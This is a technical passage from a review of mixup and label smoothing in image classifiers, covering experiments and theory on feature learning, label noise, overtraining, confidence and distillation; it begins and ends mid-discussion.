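If the benefit comes early, a network should keep it after training switches to ordinary images. Zou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by switching mixup off after 50, 125 or 150 of 200 epochs. With a ResNet-18 and no other augmentation, stopping at 125 gave substantially higher accuracy than using mixup throughout. Soon after the switch, the loss on the ordinary training images fell almost to zero, so the network was fitting their one-hot labels with high confidence. Its accuracy on new images did not fall as a result.

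With random cropping, flipping and weight decay added, stopping mixup at 150 epochs beat using it throughout training for all four networks tested. LeNet and VGG-16, the two with less capacity, improved the most.

This result counts against any explanation that requires the network to end up matching mixup's soft targets. It is weaker evidence for the rare-feature explanation in particular. A small network underfits mixed images, so it should benefit from a final phase on easier, unmixed images whatever features it has learned. This phase also removes the difference in contrast between mixed training images and ordinary test images. Still, a benefit early in training is consistent with the decline in performance that can follow very long training with mixup.

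### Different weights for images and labels

The straight-line explanation depends on images and labels sharing the same λ. Zou and colleagues broke the link on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and VGG-16:

| Training | Weight of the heavier image | Weight of its label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary mixup | random, 0.5 to 1 | the same |
| Reversed | random, 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 minus the image weight |
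| Independent | random, 0.5 to 1 | a separate random value, 0.5 to 1 |
| Fixed | 0.7 | 0.8 |

In the reversed version, a picture that is 90 per cent cat gets a label of only 0.6 cat, while an equal mix of a cat and a dog gets a one-hot label. Even so, all the altered versions clearly beat standard training, and some matched or exceeded ordinary mixup.

A network would probably not benefit from this if the gain came from learning the right function between examples. Collins and colleagues' experiments with human judgements also suggested that the exact shape of the change between classes matters little. The rare-feature mechanism allows for a benefit because the harmful pushes from a cow mixed with a horse cancel for any label weight, provided the method applies the same weight whichever animal dominates.

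The networks in this test were trained without cropping, flipping or weight decay, so they could easily overfit, and many kinds of disturbance might have helped. The experiment is better evidence against a strict version of the straight-line account than for any alternative.

### Two features in every example

A network can also ignore a feature that is not rare at all, simply because another one is sufficient. Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, study data in which each class has two features and every example contains both. In their simplest version an example is

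x = βv₁ + (1 − β)v₂,

with β drawn evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. When one feature is strong, the other is weak. Either one identifies the class, so standard training can drive the loss to zero with v₁ alone.

They compare this with midpoint mixup, in which λ is always one half. For example, a linear classifier for two classes might give v₁ a weight of 10 and v₂ a weight of 0 in both classes. When midpoint mixup combines an example of the first class with β = 0.9 and an example of the second with β = 0.1, the logits are 4.5 and 0.5. The classifier therefore gives the first class a probability of 0.98, when the target is one half. The loss is 2.02, compared with a minimum of 0.69. The classifier can get every midpoint right only if its logits don't depend on β, which requires equal weights on both features.

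The argument is exact only for midpoints. With several values of λ, a classifier whose logits are constant on the real examples can't match all the targets at once. Chidambaram and colleagues still expect ordinary mixup to learn the two features almost equally.

They prove a similar result for a two-layer network with many classes. At the random starting weights, the network responds slightly more strongly to one of a class's two features. Standard training widens that difference until the loss is too small for the network to learn the other feature. The trained network can then recognise examples of almost every class by only one particular feature, whereas a network trained with midpoint mixup can recognise every class by either feature.

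The theorem doesn't predict higher accuracy on ordinary test data, where both features are present and one is enough. It matters when the test images lack a feature that the training images had. Its conditions are also far from those used in practice. The patch dimension must grow at least as fast as the twentieth power of the number of classes, although the paper notes that looser conditions would probably work.

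To test the idea on real images, they attached a second picture to every training image as extra colour channels. For each class, the second picture always came from the same other class, so it also reliably indicated the label. A random factor made one picture fainter as the other became stronger. At test time the extra channels were blank. The table gives the test error of a ResNet-18 in per cent, averaged over five runs.

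| Training | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.55 | 27.77 | 69.28 |
| Midpoint mixup | 14.84 | 22.29 | 53.61 |
| Ordinary mixup, α = 1 | 9.66 | 18.52 | 53.42 |

Mixup helped the network learn both the original picture and the attached one, but some of the gain would probably have appeared without the attached pictures. Ordinary mixup removed 33 per cent of the errors on the modified CIFAR-10 images and 23 per cent on the modified CIFAR-100 images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on unmodified images, it removed 25 and 18 per cent, although the training settings differed.

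### Hiding features and mixing them

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, reach a less favourable conclusion about mixing. They distinguish two effects of augmentation. Cropping an image, or masking a square of it (Cutout), sometimes hides a feature completely. If the crop removes an aeroplane's nose, the network has to learn the tail. Mixing leaves both the nose and the tail visible but fainter, and adds features of another class.

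In their model, an example's own features have a strength of at least 1, and features of other classes have a strength of at most 0.4, so the gap is at least 0.6. If mixing weakens the first by 0.2 and strengthens the second by 0.2, the smallest gap falls to 0.2, and the network needs weights about three times as large to separate the classes equally well. Mixing therefore makes the network respond more strongly to the features it already uses, which protects it against noise. It doesn't make the network learn the missing feature, and accuracy on clean test images stays the same.

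This doesn't contradict the midpoint result, because the two analyses make different assumptions. In the data of Chidambaram and colleagues, the two features compensate for each other, so using both makes the output steadier. Li and colleagues assume no such link. They also assume that an image's own features remain stronger after mixing, which isn't true of nearly equal mixes.

Their accuracy figures, in per cent, are for two convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes.

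| Training | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | DenseNet-121, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 63.69 | 73.75 | 50.65 | 62.28 |
| Cropping | 69.27 | 77.83 | 56.22 | 65.32 |
| Cutout | 66.86 | 77.60 | 54.56 | 64.63 |
| Mixup | 67.41 | 75.55 | 54.93 | 64.93 |
| CutMix | 71.53 | 79.24 | 59.13 | 68.20 |
| Cropping and mixup | 71.39 | 79.59 | 58.92 | 68.05 |

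Cropping and mixup together improve DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 by 5.8 points, almost the sum of their separate gains, as one would expect if they do different things. CutMix, which hides part of an image and adds part of another, beats mixup in every column. Oh and Yun (2024) likewise rank CutMix above Cutout, and Cutout above standard training, at extracting rare features in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*.

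However, accuracy alone doesn't show which features a network has learned. Mixup alone also raised accuracy on these ordinary test images, by 1.8 to 4.3 points. The theory can explain this gain only if the test images are noisier than the training images.

### When only the steadiest feature survives

Chidambaram and Ge (2025), in *For Better or for Worse?*, prove a seemingly opposite result for a linear classifier with two classes. They divide the input features into two groups. The first hardly varies within a class, while the second varies a lot but separates the classes by a wider margin on every example. With weight decay, or at the maximum-margin solution, the second group accounts for at least half of the squared length of the weight vector. With label smoothing or mixup, the weight on the second group approaches zero as the first group varies less within each class.

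The proof for label smoothing uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average. As before, we flip the signs of one class so that a positive logit z is always correct.

1. The smoothed loss is convex in z and has its minimum at a finite logit z\*. Over the range of logits that matter, its curvature lies between two positive numbers, c and C.
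2. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is at least the loss at the average logit, and therefore at least the loss at z\*. Variation in the logits adds at least c/2 and at most C/2 times their variance.
3. A classifier that uses only the steady inputs can bring its average logit to z\*. Its excess loss is then at most C/2 times a variance that is close to zero.
4. A classifier with appreciable weight on the other inputs has logits that vary, so its excess loss is at least c/2 times a variance that isn't close to zero. It can't be the best one.

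The argument fails for standard cross-entropy, which has no finite minimum. When the weights are penalised, the most separable inputs raise the logits for the smallest penalty, and variation in those inputs adds comparatively little to the loss.

For mixup, the same argument applies separately to each value of λ and each pair of classes. No single set of weights matches the target for every λ, but weights that use only the steady inputs can reach the lowest loss that Jensen's inequality allows.

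The theorem is close to the alignment with Fisher's discriminant that Beck and colleagues found for finite targets.

For networks in general, Chidambaram and Ge prove only that the label-smoothing loss or the mixup loss stays above its minimum if the outputs vary within a class. This doesn't establish which features a network uses to keep its outputs constant within each class.

### An example with two features

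A small dataset shows how the same preference can help or harm. After the sign flip, the first feature always equals 1, and the second equals 2 or 6 with equal probability. The second feature is more separable because even its smallest value is twice the first.

The maximum-margin classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives every example a logit of at least 1. Its weights are 0.2 on the first feature and 0.4 on the second, which give logits of 1 and 2.6. For label smoothing with ε = 0.1, z\* is 2.94. Only a weight of 2.94 on the first feature and 0 on the second gives every example that logit. Mixup also puts no weight on the second feature.

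All these classifiers are perfect on the training data. Suppose that in new data one feature keeps its relation to the class and the other reverses it:

| New data | Maximum-margin logits | Label-smoothing logit |
|---|---|---|
| Both features as in training | 1.0 and 2.6 | 2.94 |
| Varying feature reversed | −0.6 and −2.2 | 2.94 |
| Steady feature reversed | 0.6 and 2.2 | −2.94 |

The second row could describe a stop sign photographed against changing scenery. The sign looks much the same every time, so the classifier trained with label smoothing correctly ignores the background. The third row could describe a photographer's mark that appeared on every picture of one class. The label-smoothing classifier then relies entirely on the mark and gets every new example wrong, while the maximum-margin classifier gets every one right.

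The steady feature doesn't have to be constant. If it took the values 0.9 and 1.1 independently of the varying feature, Fisher's rule would give it 100 times as much weight as the varying feature, and the varying feature would supply only about 4 per cent of the average logit.

### Marked pixels and coloured digits

Chidambaram and Ge added consistent but misleading clues to real images. In the first experiment, they kept two classes from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and replaced the first pixel value in each training image with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. The mark was faint, because the other pixel values had a standard deviation of about 1. They left the test images unmarked and trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, with 20 settings each of weight decay (0 to 0.1), label smoothing (ε from 0 to 0.75) and mixup (α from 0 to 8).

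Test error was high at every setting of label smoothing and mixup, and much lower at every positive setting of weight decay. Weight decay keeps the classifier from using the mark because doing so would require a large weight. To produce a logit of 2.94 from an input of 0.1, the classifier needs a weight of 29, whose square is about 870. At the smallest positive setting of weight decay, about 0.005, the penalty on that weight alone is 2.3, whereas ignoring the image and giving both classes equal probability would result in a loss of only 0.69.

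In the second experiment, each of the ten MNIST digits had its own background colour in training, and the test set swapped these colours among the digits. The backgrounds were very dark, with colour values of at most 16 out of 255. A two-layer network with 2,048 hidden units showed the same pattern over the same range of settings.

The experiments show that label smoothing and mixup don't protect against a steady shortcut. They are less convincing as evidence that the methods create the problem:

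- In the pixel experiment, standard training without weight decay also had a high error. Chidambaram and Ge attribute this to training that stopped well short of the maximum-margin solution.
- The dark backgrounds were necessary for weight decay to succeed. A bright background would have been more separable than the digit, and weight decay would have favoured it too.
- They report the same pixel results for marks as faint as 0.00001. A logit of 2.94 would then need a weight of almost 300,000. Their optimiser changes a weight by roughly 0.005 per step, so training could not have come close, and something other than the mark must have kept the error high. Ordinary overfitting is a likely cause, and weight decay reduces that as well.

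Adding a small weight decay of 0.0005 to label smoothing and mixup made no difference in the pixel experiment. By the same arithmetic, the penalty on a weight of 29 is only about 0.2, which is too small to stop the model from using the mark. A stronger penalty might stop it.

Random noise on the inputs might help too, because it shrinks a linear predictor's weights most in directions where the inputs vary least. Hanselle and colleagues show that mixup strengthens this effect under squared error. At α = 1, combining noise with mixup acts like using noise alone with 1.5 times the variance. Mixup could therefore favour a faint mark when used alone but work against it when noise is also added.

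On unmodified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both methods lowered a ResNet-18's test error and the variance within each class of its last hidden layer. Chidambaram and Ge describe this as only a correlation. They also measured variance in absolute terms, so it falls whenever the features become smaller, as they may when the logits have a finite target. Guo et al. found tighter clusters on a relative measure too, so at least for label smoothing, the effect is probably not just due to scale. Chidambaram and Ge suggest penalising the variance directly as a next step, which would test whether lower variance causes the improvement in test error.

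### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

Training with mixup can make a model learn more features on one dataset and fewer on another because mixup favours whatever keeps the output steady within a class. In the two-feature data of Chidambaram and colleagues, the strength of either feature alone has a variance of 0.053, but the two strengths always add up to 1, so using both removes the variation. In the data of Zou and colleagues, common and rare features are fixed vectors while the noise differs in every example, so the rare features vary less than the noise. Chidambaram and Ge make both points, and in their own model mixup drops a feature because that feature only adds variation.

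The papers also use different baselines. Those in which networks learn more features with mixup compare it with standard training that has no weight penalty and neglects the second or rare feature. Chidambaram and Ge compare it with weight decay. A network trained with mixup might therefore learn more features than one trained without a penalty, and still rely more on a faint shortcut than one trained with strong weight decay.

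Label smoothing favours steady features because its target is finite, so for this method the fourth view adds little to the first except a description of its consequences. Only mixing strengthens rare features, since label smoothing never puts a black cow and a brown cow in the same patch. This additional way of improving features may partly explain why mixup gives larger gains than label smoothing on small image datasets.

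Neither method can determine whether the steadiest feature is the right one, because a stop sign and a photographer's mark can predict the class equally reliably in the training set. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, define a shortcut as a feature that predicts the class only under particular training conditions. They point out that, without added assumptions about how the data arose, even data from several sets of conditions don't fully identify which features are sensitive to a change in conditions.

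## Whether the label change does the work, and whether to fit it fully

The four views disagree on whether mixup's gain comes from the changed label or the changed image, and on whether a network should match the altered targets as closely as it can. Experiments can check both points. If the altered target is the right answer, a closer match should improve predictions on new data. If it instead acts as a penalty or changes what the network learns early on, it might have its full effect long before the network matches it closely.

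### Changing one half of mixup at a time

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of mixup separately on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. In some runs they mixed the images but kept the one-hot label of the image with the larger weight. In others they smoothed the labels without mixing the images, or did both independently. Standard training and mixup work best with different amounts of weight decay, so they ran every version with two amounts. The table gives the test error in per cent.

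| Training | Weight decay 0.0001 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.53 | 5.18 |
| Mixup | 4.24 | 4.68 |
| Mixup, partner chosen from the 200 nearest images | 4.98 | 5.26 |
| Images mixed, label of the heavier image | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Images mixed only within a class | 5.23 | 5.55 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 5.25 | 5.02 |
| Images mixed, labels smoothed with ε = 0.2 | 4.98 | 5.06 |

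With the better weight decay for each version, mixup lowers the error by 0.94 points. Mixing the images alone lowers it by 0.01, label smoothing alone by 0.16, and combining the two without linking the labels to the mix by 0.20. Almost four fifths of the gain appears only when the labels are mixed in the same proportions as the images. Mixup also improves more on standard training at the weaker weight decay (1.29 points) than at the stronger one (0.50), which suggests that it partly substitutes for weight decay, as expected under the penalty view.

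Judging these differences requires knowing how much results vary between runs. Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 50 times without mixup and 100 times with it. Their confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.12 points between runs. The gain from label smoothing could therefore be due to chance, but mixup's lead over every other row is too large to be explained that way.

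Mixed labels don't help by themselves either. Zhang and colleagues also paired them with averages of the network's internal activations instead of averaged images. At the weaker weight decay, the error was 4.44 per cent when they mixed at the first of five points in the network, but 5.95 per cent at the fourth, which was worse than with standard training. The labels were the same in both cases, so whether they help depends on the activations they are paired with.

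### One-hot labels can do the same job

Zhang and colleagues' version, which gives each mixed image the label of the heavier image, seems to test mixed images without mixed labels, but it also changes which class the network should predict on average. Archambault and colleagues had already proved the equivalence that Zhang, Deng and colleagues used for their penalty, in which mixup has the same average loss as one-hot labels on mixed images. In this one-hot form, at α = 1, the weight λ of the labelled image has density 2λ, so the labelled image is the lighter of the two in a quarter of mixes. On average, then, mixup, with an error of 4.24 per cent, differs from the heavier-label version, with 5.17 per cent, only in giving those mixes the lighter image's label.

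Inoue (2018), in *Data Augmentation by Pairing Samples for Images Classification*, averaged pairs of random images and gave each mix the one-hot label of the first image. Nothing in the mix shows which image came first, so with ten classes the training accuracy can't exceed about 55 per cent. Yet after a final phase of training on ordinary images, mixing had reduced the error from 8.22 to 6.93 per cent for a small network on CIFAR-10, and from 33.5 to 29.0 per cent for an older network on ImageNet. Weighting the two labels equally instead made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as the equivalence predicts.

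Inoue also overlaid images from outside the training set, whose labels the network never saw. This changed the input without exchanging labels, and it lowered the error for all but the smallest training set. Overlaying training images lowered the error considerably more. Changing the images therefore helps somewhat on its own, but also using both images' labels helps more.

The exact proportions in the label matter little. Archambault and colleagues searched for better curves relating the label's weight to the image's weight. The best curve they found gives a 90:10 mix a label of about 82:18 on CIFAR-100 and about 95:5 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the error with this curve was 21.86 per cent, compared with 21.94 for ordinary mixup, and on CIFAR-10 the errors were nearly equal. The small improvement on CIFAR-100 may come partly from selecting the best curve in the search. Zou and colleagues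 also found that separate weights for images and labels could work.

This adds to the evidence that the label need not change in strict proportion to the mix of the two images, since a moderately curved relationship works just as well. Giving the mixed image only the label of the image with the larger weight, so that the label switches abruptly at the midpoint, loses most of the gain.

### Keeping the original examples in the loss

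Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, add the mixup loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it:

loss = cross-entropy on the original example + η × cross-entropy on a mixed example.

They usually set η to 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. WideResNet-28-10 is a wide 28-layer network.

| Network and dataset | Standard | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
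| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 96.14 | 97.01 | 97.46 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.58 | 82.60 | 83.25 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95.19 | 96.05 | 96.71 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.19 | 80.12 | 81.52 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.60 | 77.15 | 77.68 |

RegMixup also works best with much stronger mixing. The best α was 10 or 20, so most mixes were close to half and half, whereas ordinary mixup usually does best at around 0.2. Pinto and colleagues explain that large values normally hurt because the network is never trained on anything like a test image. RegMixup avoids that problem by also training on the original examples.

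On the target view, this result suggests that the targets between examples matter. The ordinary loss pushes the network towards full confidence on the original images, and few mixes lie close enough to those images to counter this. Mixup's gain therefore doesn't depend on softer targets at or near the training examples. One-hot targets at the examples are also compatible with evenly split targets halfway between examples of different classes, since the mixup-optimal classifier normally has both.

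The penalty view fits at least as well, and Pinto and colleagues themselves call the mixed term a regulariser. RegMixup also processes two images for every one that mixup processes, and takes about 1.5 times as long as standard training, compared with 1.2 times for mixup. Some of its advantage may come from the extra computation, or from normalisation statistics that match ordinary images better.

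### New methods that keep or correct the label

Several recent methods avoid mixed labels. *SGD-Mix* (2025) argues that labels based only on mixing proportions can contradict what the picture shows. It keeps the main object of one image, uses another image as the background, and leaves the label unchanged.

*S^2-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) mixes an image with parts of itself. It cuts out conspicuous patches, blends them with fractal patterns, rotates or blurs them, then enlarges them and lays them over the original. The label stays one-hot. On CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 78.04 to 81.73 per cent, while mixup reached 79.12. With a larger ResNeXt-50, the advantage almost disappeared, at 82.22 against 82.10.

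These results show that changing the images can produce a large gain without changing the labels. They don't show that mixup's gain comes from its images, because mixup's images are different. The fractals seem to matter a lot, since self-mixing without them reached only 79.54 per cent on ResNet-18. The best results, 82.74 and 84.91 per cent, came from alternating the method with mixup, CutMix and a similar method, all of which mix labels.

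*OA-CutMix* (2026) does the opposite, keeping CutMix's images but correcting the labels. It uses object outlines to measure how much of each object is visible, so a patch of empty sky cut from a picture of an aeroplane no longer counts towards the aeroplane label. Accuracy is higher than with CutMix, so a better label can help even when the images stay the same. This supports the third view more than the first, since the corrected label matches the picture better.

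### The lowest possible mixup loss

To ask whether a network should fit mixup's targets fully, we need to know what a full fit looks like. As with a smoothed label, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the target, which for two examples of different classes is

−λ ln λ − (1 − λ) ln(1 − λ).

At α = 1, every λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average of −λ ln λ is then 1/4, and by symmetry so is the average of the other term, so the entropy averages 1/2. If both examples belong to the same class, the target is one-hot and its entropy is zero. With K classes of equal size this happens in one pair out of K, so the lowest possible loss is

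(1 − 1/K) × 1/2 = (K − 1)/(2K).

This lower bound on the mixup loss is 0.45 for ten classes and 0.495 for a hundred. The formula holds only for α = 1. With a very large α, almost every mix is half and half, and the bound for ten classes approaches 0.9 × ln 2, or about 0.62. If different mixes produce the same input but have different targets, no network can reach these values.

### Accuracy falls while the training loss improves

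Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, derived this limit and then tried to get close to it by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs, far longer than usual, without cropping or flipping the images. For each training length, they averaged the test accuracy over ten runs, taking the accuracy in each run from the epoch with the lowest training loss.

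With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs and kept falling, although the training loss was still improving. Accuracy did not decline with standard training, but mixup stayed ahead for about the first 400 epochs. The same thing happened earlier when training used only 30 per cent of the images. An epoch on the smaller dataset also has fewer training steps, so the decline starts even earlier when measured in steps.

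The CIFAR-100 experiments used a ResNet-34, because a larger network can get closer to the lowest possible loss. Accuracy with mixup again declined over 1,600 epochs. The experiments without augmentation didn't include a reduced version of CIFAR-100, because the results varied too much from run to run. The accuracy of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 also declined with mixup and hardly changed with standard training. The difference between mixup and standard training was less clear on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where accuracy with standard training also declined when it used all the images.

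Liu and colleagues trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for up to 7,000 epochs and found that cropping and flipping delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Part of the delay is only apparent, because an epoch on a tenth of the data has only a tenth as many steps.

This is the strongest evidence against the idea that mixup's target is simply the right one to fit, though the comparison with standard training is a little uneven. On CIFAR-10, the gradient in standard training was almost zero by about epoch 130, so further epochs could change little. Mixup's gradient grew before levelling off, so further training kept changing the network.

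On CIFAR-10 images with strong added noise, accuracy kept improving with longer mixup training instead of declining. This agrees with Li and colleagues' theory that mixing protects against noise without teaching the network new features.

### Why mixup's labels can act as noise

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to label noise that mixup itself creates. Let fₖ(x) be the true probability of class k for an input x. For a mix x̃ of x and x′, mixup's target is λfₖ(x) + (1 − λ)fₖ(x′), while the true probability is fₖ(x̃). Their theorem is that the chance of a wrong label is at least

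½ × the largest value, over all classes, of |fₖ(x̃) − λfₖ(x) − (1 − λ)fₖ(x′)|.

Suppose a mix of 70 per cent cat and 30 per cent dog still clearly shows a cat. A label drawn from mixup's target is then wrong with probability 0.3, and the theorem's lower bound is 0.15. The bound is zero only if the true class probabilities change linearly between the two examples. In the worst case, called manifold intrusion, the mix belongs to a third class, so the label is always wrong.

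The theorem's bound holds if the two labels are drawn at random from their distributions, but Liu and colleagues define them as the most probable class under each distribution. With that definition, both labels in the example would be "cat" and would never disagree, which contradicts the bound.

A more basic difficulty is that a transparent overlay of a cat and a dog may have no true label. In that case, the amount of label noise depends on how we choose to extend the true probabilities to such pictures. We could use human judgements, but Collins and colleagues found no benefit from replacing mixup's straight line with a curve fitted to those judgements.

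### How training can learn the pattern before the noise

To explain the timing, Liu and colleagues analyse a simpler problem with squared error. The model's output is θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a fixed list of features and training changes only the weights θ. There are more mixed examples than weights, so the model can't memorise each example separately. Let θ\* be the weights that fit the correct answers, and let θ_noise be the shift that mixup's errors cause. Starting from θ₀, gradient descent with very small steps gives

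θₜ − θ\* = e^(−ηAt)(θ₀ − θ\*) + (I − e^(−ηAt))θ_noise,

where η is the learning rate, t is time, I is the identity matrix and A records how strongly the features vary, separately and together. The first term is what the model still has to learn, and it shrinks to zero. The second is the effect of the noise, and it grows from zero to θ_noise. At the end of training the weights are θ\* + θ_noise, which is the exact solution to the mixup problem and the wrong solution to the original one.

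The same exponential controls both terms, so the formula alone doesn't imply that the model learns the pattern before the noise. That order depends on differences between directions in the feature space. Training is fast in directions where the features vary a lot and slow where they vary little, and noise shifts the weights most in the slow directions.

In an example with two directions, the variances are 1 and 0.01 and the correct weights are 1 and 0.1. Noise shifts the fully fitted weights by 0.1 and 1, up or down with equal probability, and both weights start at zero. The average squared error on new data is 1.00 at the start, 0.010 at ηt = 5 and 0.020 at the end of training. By ηt = 5 the model has almost finished learning the first weight, which carries most of the signal. The second weight has barely moved, and training it further would mostly fit noise.

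Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a small simulation, where they trained the last layer of a network on 20 examples labelled by a second, fixed random network. With mixup, the test error fell and then rose, and the rise began earlier when every mix was half and half. With standard training, the error levelled off above mixup's lowest error. This supports the mechanism for regression with fixed features, but not for a deep classifier whose features change during training.

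Keeping the original examples doesn't prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with RegMixup for up to 1,200 epochs. With η = 2, the results were nearly the same as with mixup. With η = 0.1, the decline still occurred, but it began later and was less harmful.

### Mixed images with targets that fit them

If wrong labels cause the decline, long training on mixed images should be harmless when the labels suit the images. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, came close to testing this. They mixed images with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and trained a ResNet-50 student to match a large teacher network's output on the same mixed images, without using the original labels.

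On four datasets of about 1,000 to 76,000 training images, the student kept approaching the teacher's accuracy and did not overfit in runs of up to a million epochs. On ImageNet, its accuracy rose with every increase in training length and reached 82.31 per cent. When Beyer and colleagues instead computed one fixed target for each image in advance, the ImageNet student began to overfit after 600 epochs.

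So neither mixed images nor very long training is harmful in itself. This favours the label-noise explanation, because a teacher's outputs come from a function that another network can learn, which leaves the student no contradictory labels to memorise. But the teacher had also learned from a much larger dataset, so its targets contained information that mixup's labels lack. Matching the teacher on ordinary cropped images, without mixing, also avoided overfitting on ImageNet. The important condition seems to be that the teacher computes each target from the exact image the student sees.

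### Switching mixup off

When Liu and colleagues switched from mixup to standard training at a suitable epoch, the decline on CIFAR-10 and SVHN disappeared. Switching too early lost some of mixup's benefit, and switching too late did not reverse the decline. The gradient dropped to almost zero immediately after the switch, so the network had already fitted the original examples. Zou and colleagues' early-stopping results are consistent with these findings.

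The right time to switch mixup off is harder to find than this suggests. *Mixup Without Hesitation* (2021) also conjectures that mixup helps early in training by encouraging exploration and may be harmful later, but it found that a final phase of training on unmixed images could lower accuracy, probably through overfitting. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) found that switching mixup off during the first few epochs improved results, while switching it off in other phases did not reduce the loss.

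These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "early" refers to periods of different lengths. Zou and colleagues used mixup for most of a 200-epoch run before stopping it, while the 2025 paper removes it only for the first few epochs. Zhang and colleagues had already started their speech experiments with five epochs of ordinary training, because it sped up learning. Mixup may work best after a network has learned the basics and before it starts to fit the noise. On ImageNet that period is evidently long, since mixup's results were still improving between 90 and 200 epochs.

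### Long training with label smoothing

Liu and colleagues did not test label smoothing, and there seems to be no comparable experiment for it. In theory, it should be safer to fit fully. Each image has one smoothed label, so no two targets conflict, and once the logits reach the right gap, the gradient vanishes, as it does in standard training. In the free-feature model that Guo et al. used, label smoothing and standard training also end in the same arrangement, though that model can't predict test accuracy.

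In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, the student eventually overfitted to fixed targets. Like smoothed labels, these targets were soft and stayed the same whichever part of the image the student saw, so a model trained with label smoothing might also overfit on a small dataset, particularly one with wrong labels to memorise.

### An experiment that would separate the views

A decisive test would train copies of one network on the same mixed images and change only the targets. Four kinds of target would be enough: mixup's labels, the heavier image's one-hot label, that one-hot label smoothed to match the average entropy of mixup's labels, and the outputs of a teacher trained only on the original images. Each copy would need its own weight decay and several training lengths, from 50 epochs to several thousand. At each length, the experimenters would measure accuracy before and after a short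 period of further training on unmixed images.

| View | Best targets | Very long training | After the ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new function to fit | Mixup's labels | Accuracy rises until the fit is complete | The gain shrinks as the network leaves the target |
| A penalty | Any that restrain the outputs equally | Accuracy depends on the penalty's strength | The gain shrinks without the penalty |
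| Better descriptions of the labels | The teacher's outputs | Only inaccurate targets cause a decline | No clear prediction |
| Different features | Any that strengthen the useful features early | Most of the gain appears early | The gain remains |

A fifth copy could use one of the two one-hot labels, chosen at random with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. Its average loss is the same as mixup's, so any difference in accuracy would come from the randomness. For label smoothing, the closest comparison is with MaxSup, which has the same best output for each example but corrects mistakes differently.

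Even the longest runs would need a manageable amount of compute. Liu and colleagues trained for 7,000 epochs on a tenth of CIFAR-10, which meant processing only as many images as 700 epochs on the full dataset.

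## Confidence, rejection of doubtful cases, transfer and distillation

Changing the labels also affects how confident a network is, how well its confidence separates right answers from mistakes, and how useful its features are for other tasks. These effects offer further tests of the four views. Most of the evidence concerns label smoothing, starting with *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, by Rafael Müller, Simon Kornblith and Geoffrey Hinton. They found that smoothing packs the features of each class into a tight cluster and brings a network's confidence closer to its accuracy, but makes the network a worse teacher for distillation.

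### What tight clusters leave out

The logit for class k is x·wₖ, where x is the vector of features in the last hidden layer and wₖ is the last layer's weight vector for that class. Because

‖x − wₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·wₖ + ‖wₖ‖²,

and the weight vectors usually have similar lengths, a high logit means that x is close to wₖ. A smoothed label asks for one high logit and equal logits for all the other classes. The features should therefore lie close to their own class's weights and equally far from the weights of every other class.

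To see whether this happens, Müller and colleagues chose three classes at a time and projected the features onto the plane through the classes' three weight vectors. One-hot labels gave broad clusters, and smoothing gave tight ones at the corners of a triangle. In one ImageNet example, the classes were toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench (a fish). Without smoothing, some poodles lay closer to the tench than others did, so the features recorded how much each poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing removed almost all of this variation.

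Smoothing hardly changed accuracy in these comparisons. Accuracy was 86.8 per cent without smoothing and 86.7 with it on CIFAR-10, 72.1 and 72.7 on CIFAR-100, and 80.9 in both cases on ImageNet. The networks moved towards the target that the first view describes, including equal logits for wrong classes, but much tighter clusters did not by themselves make the networks more accurate.

Müller and colleagues also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carries about which of 600 training images, drawn from two classes, the network was given. A difference that identified every image would carry ln 600, or about 6.4 nats, and one that identified only the class would carry ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, to just above ln 2.

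### Students of smoothed teachers

In distillation, a teacher that assigns similar probabilities to all the wrong classes gives its student less information. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had an error of 0.67 per cent, and its student had an error of 0.74 per cent. When label smoothing replaced dropout, the teacher's error fell to 0.59 per cent, but the student's rose to 0.91 per cent. On CIFAR-10, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly with label smoothing, and sometimes did worse. Students of teachers trained on one-hot labels did better than either group.

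Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, found the opposite. They used ResNet-50 teachers at a temperature of 1 and trained the students only on the teachers' outputs. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent.

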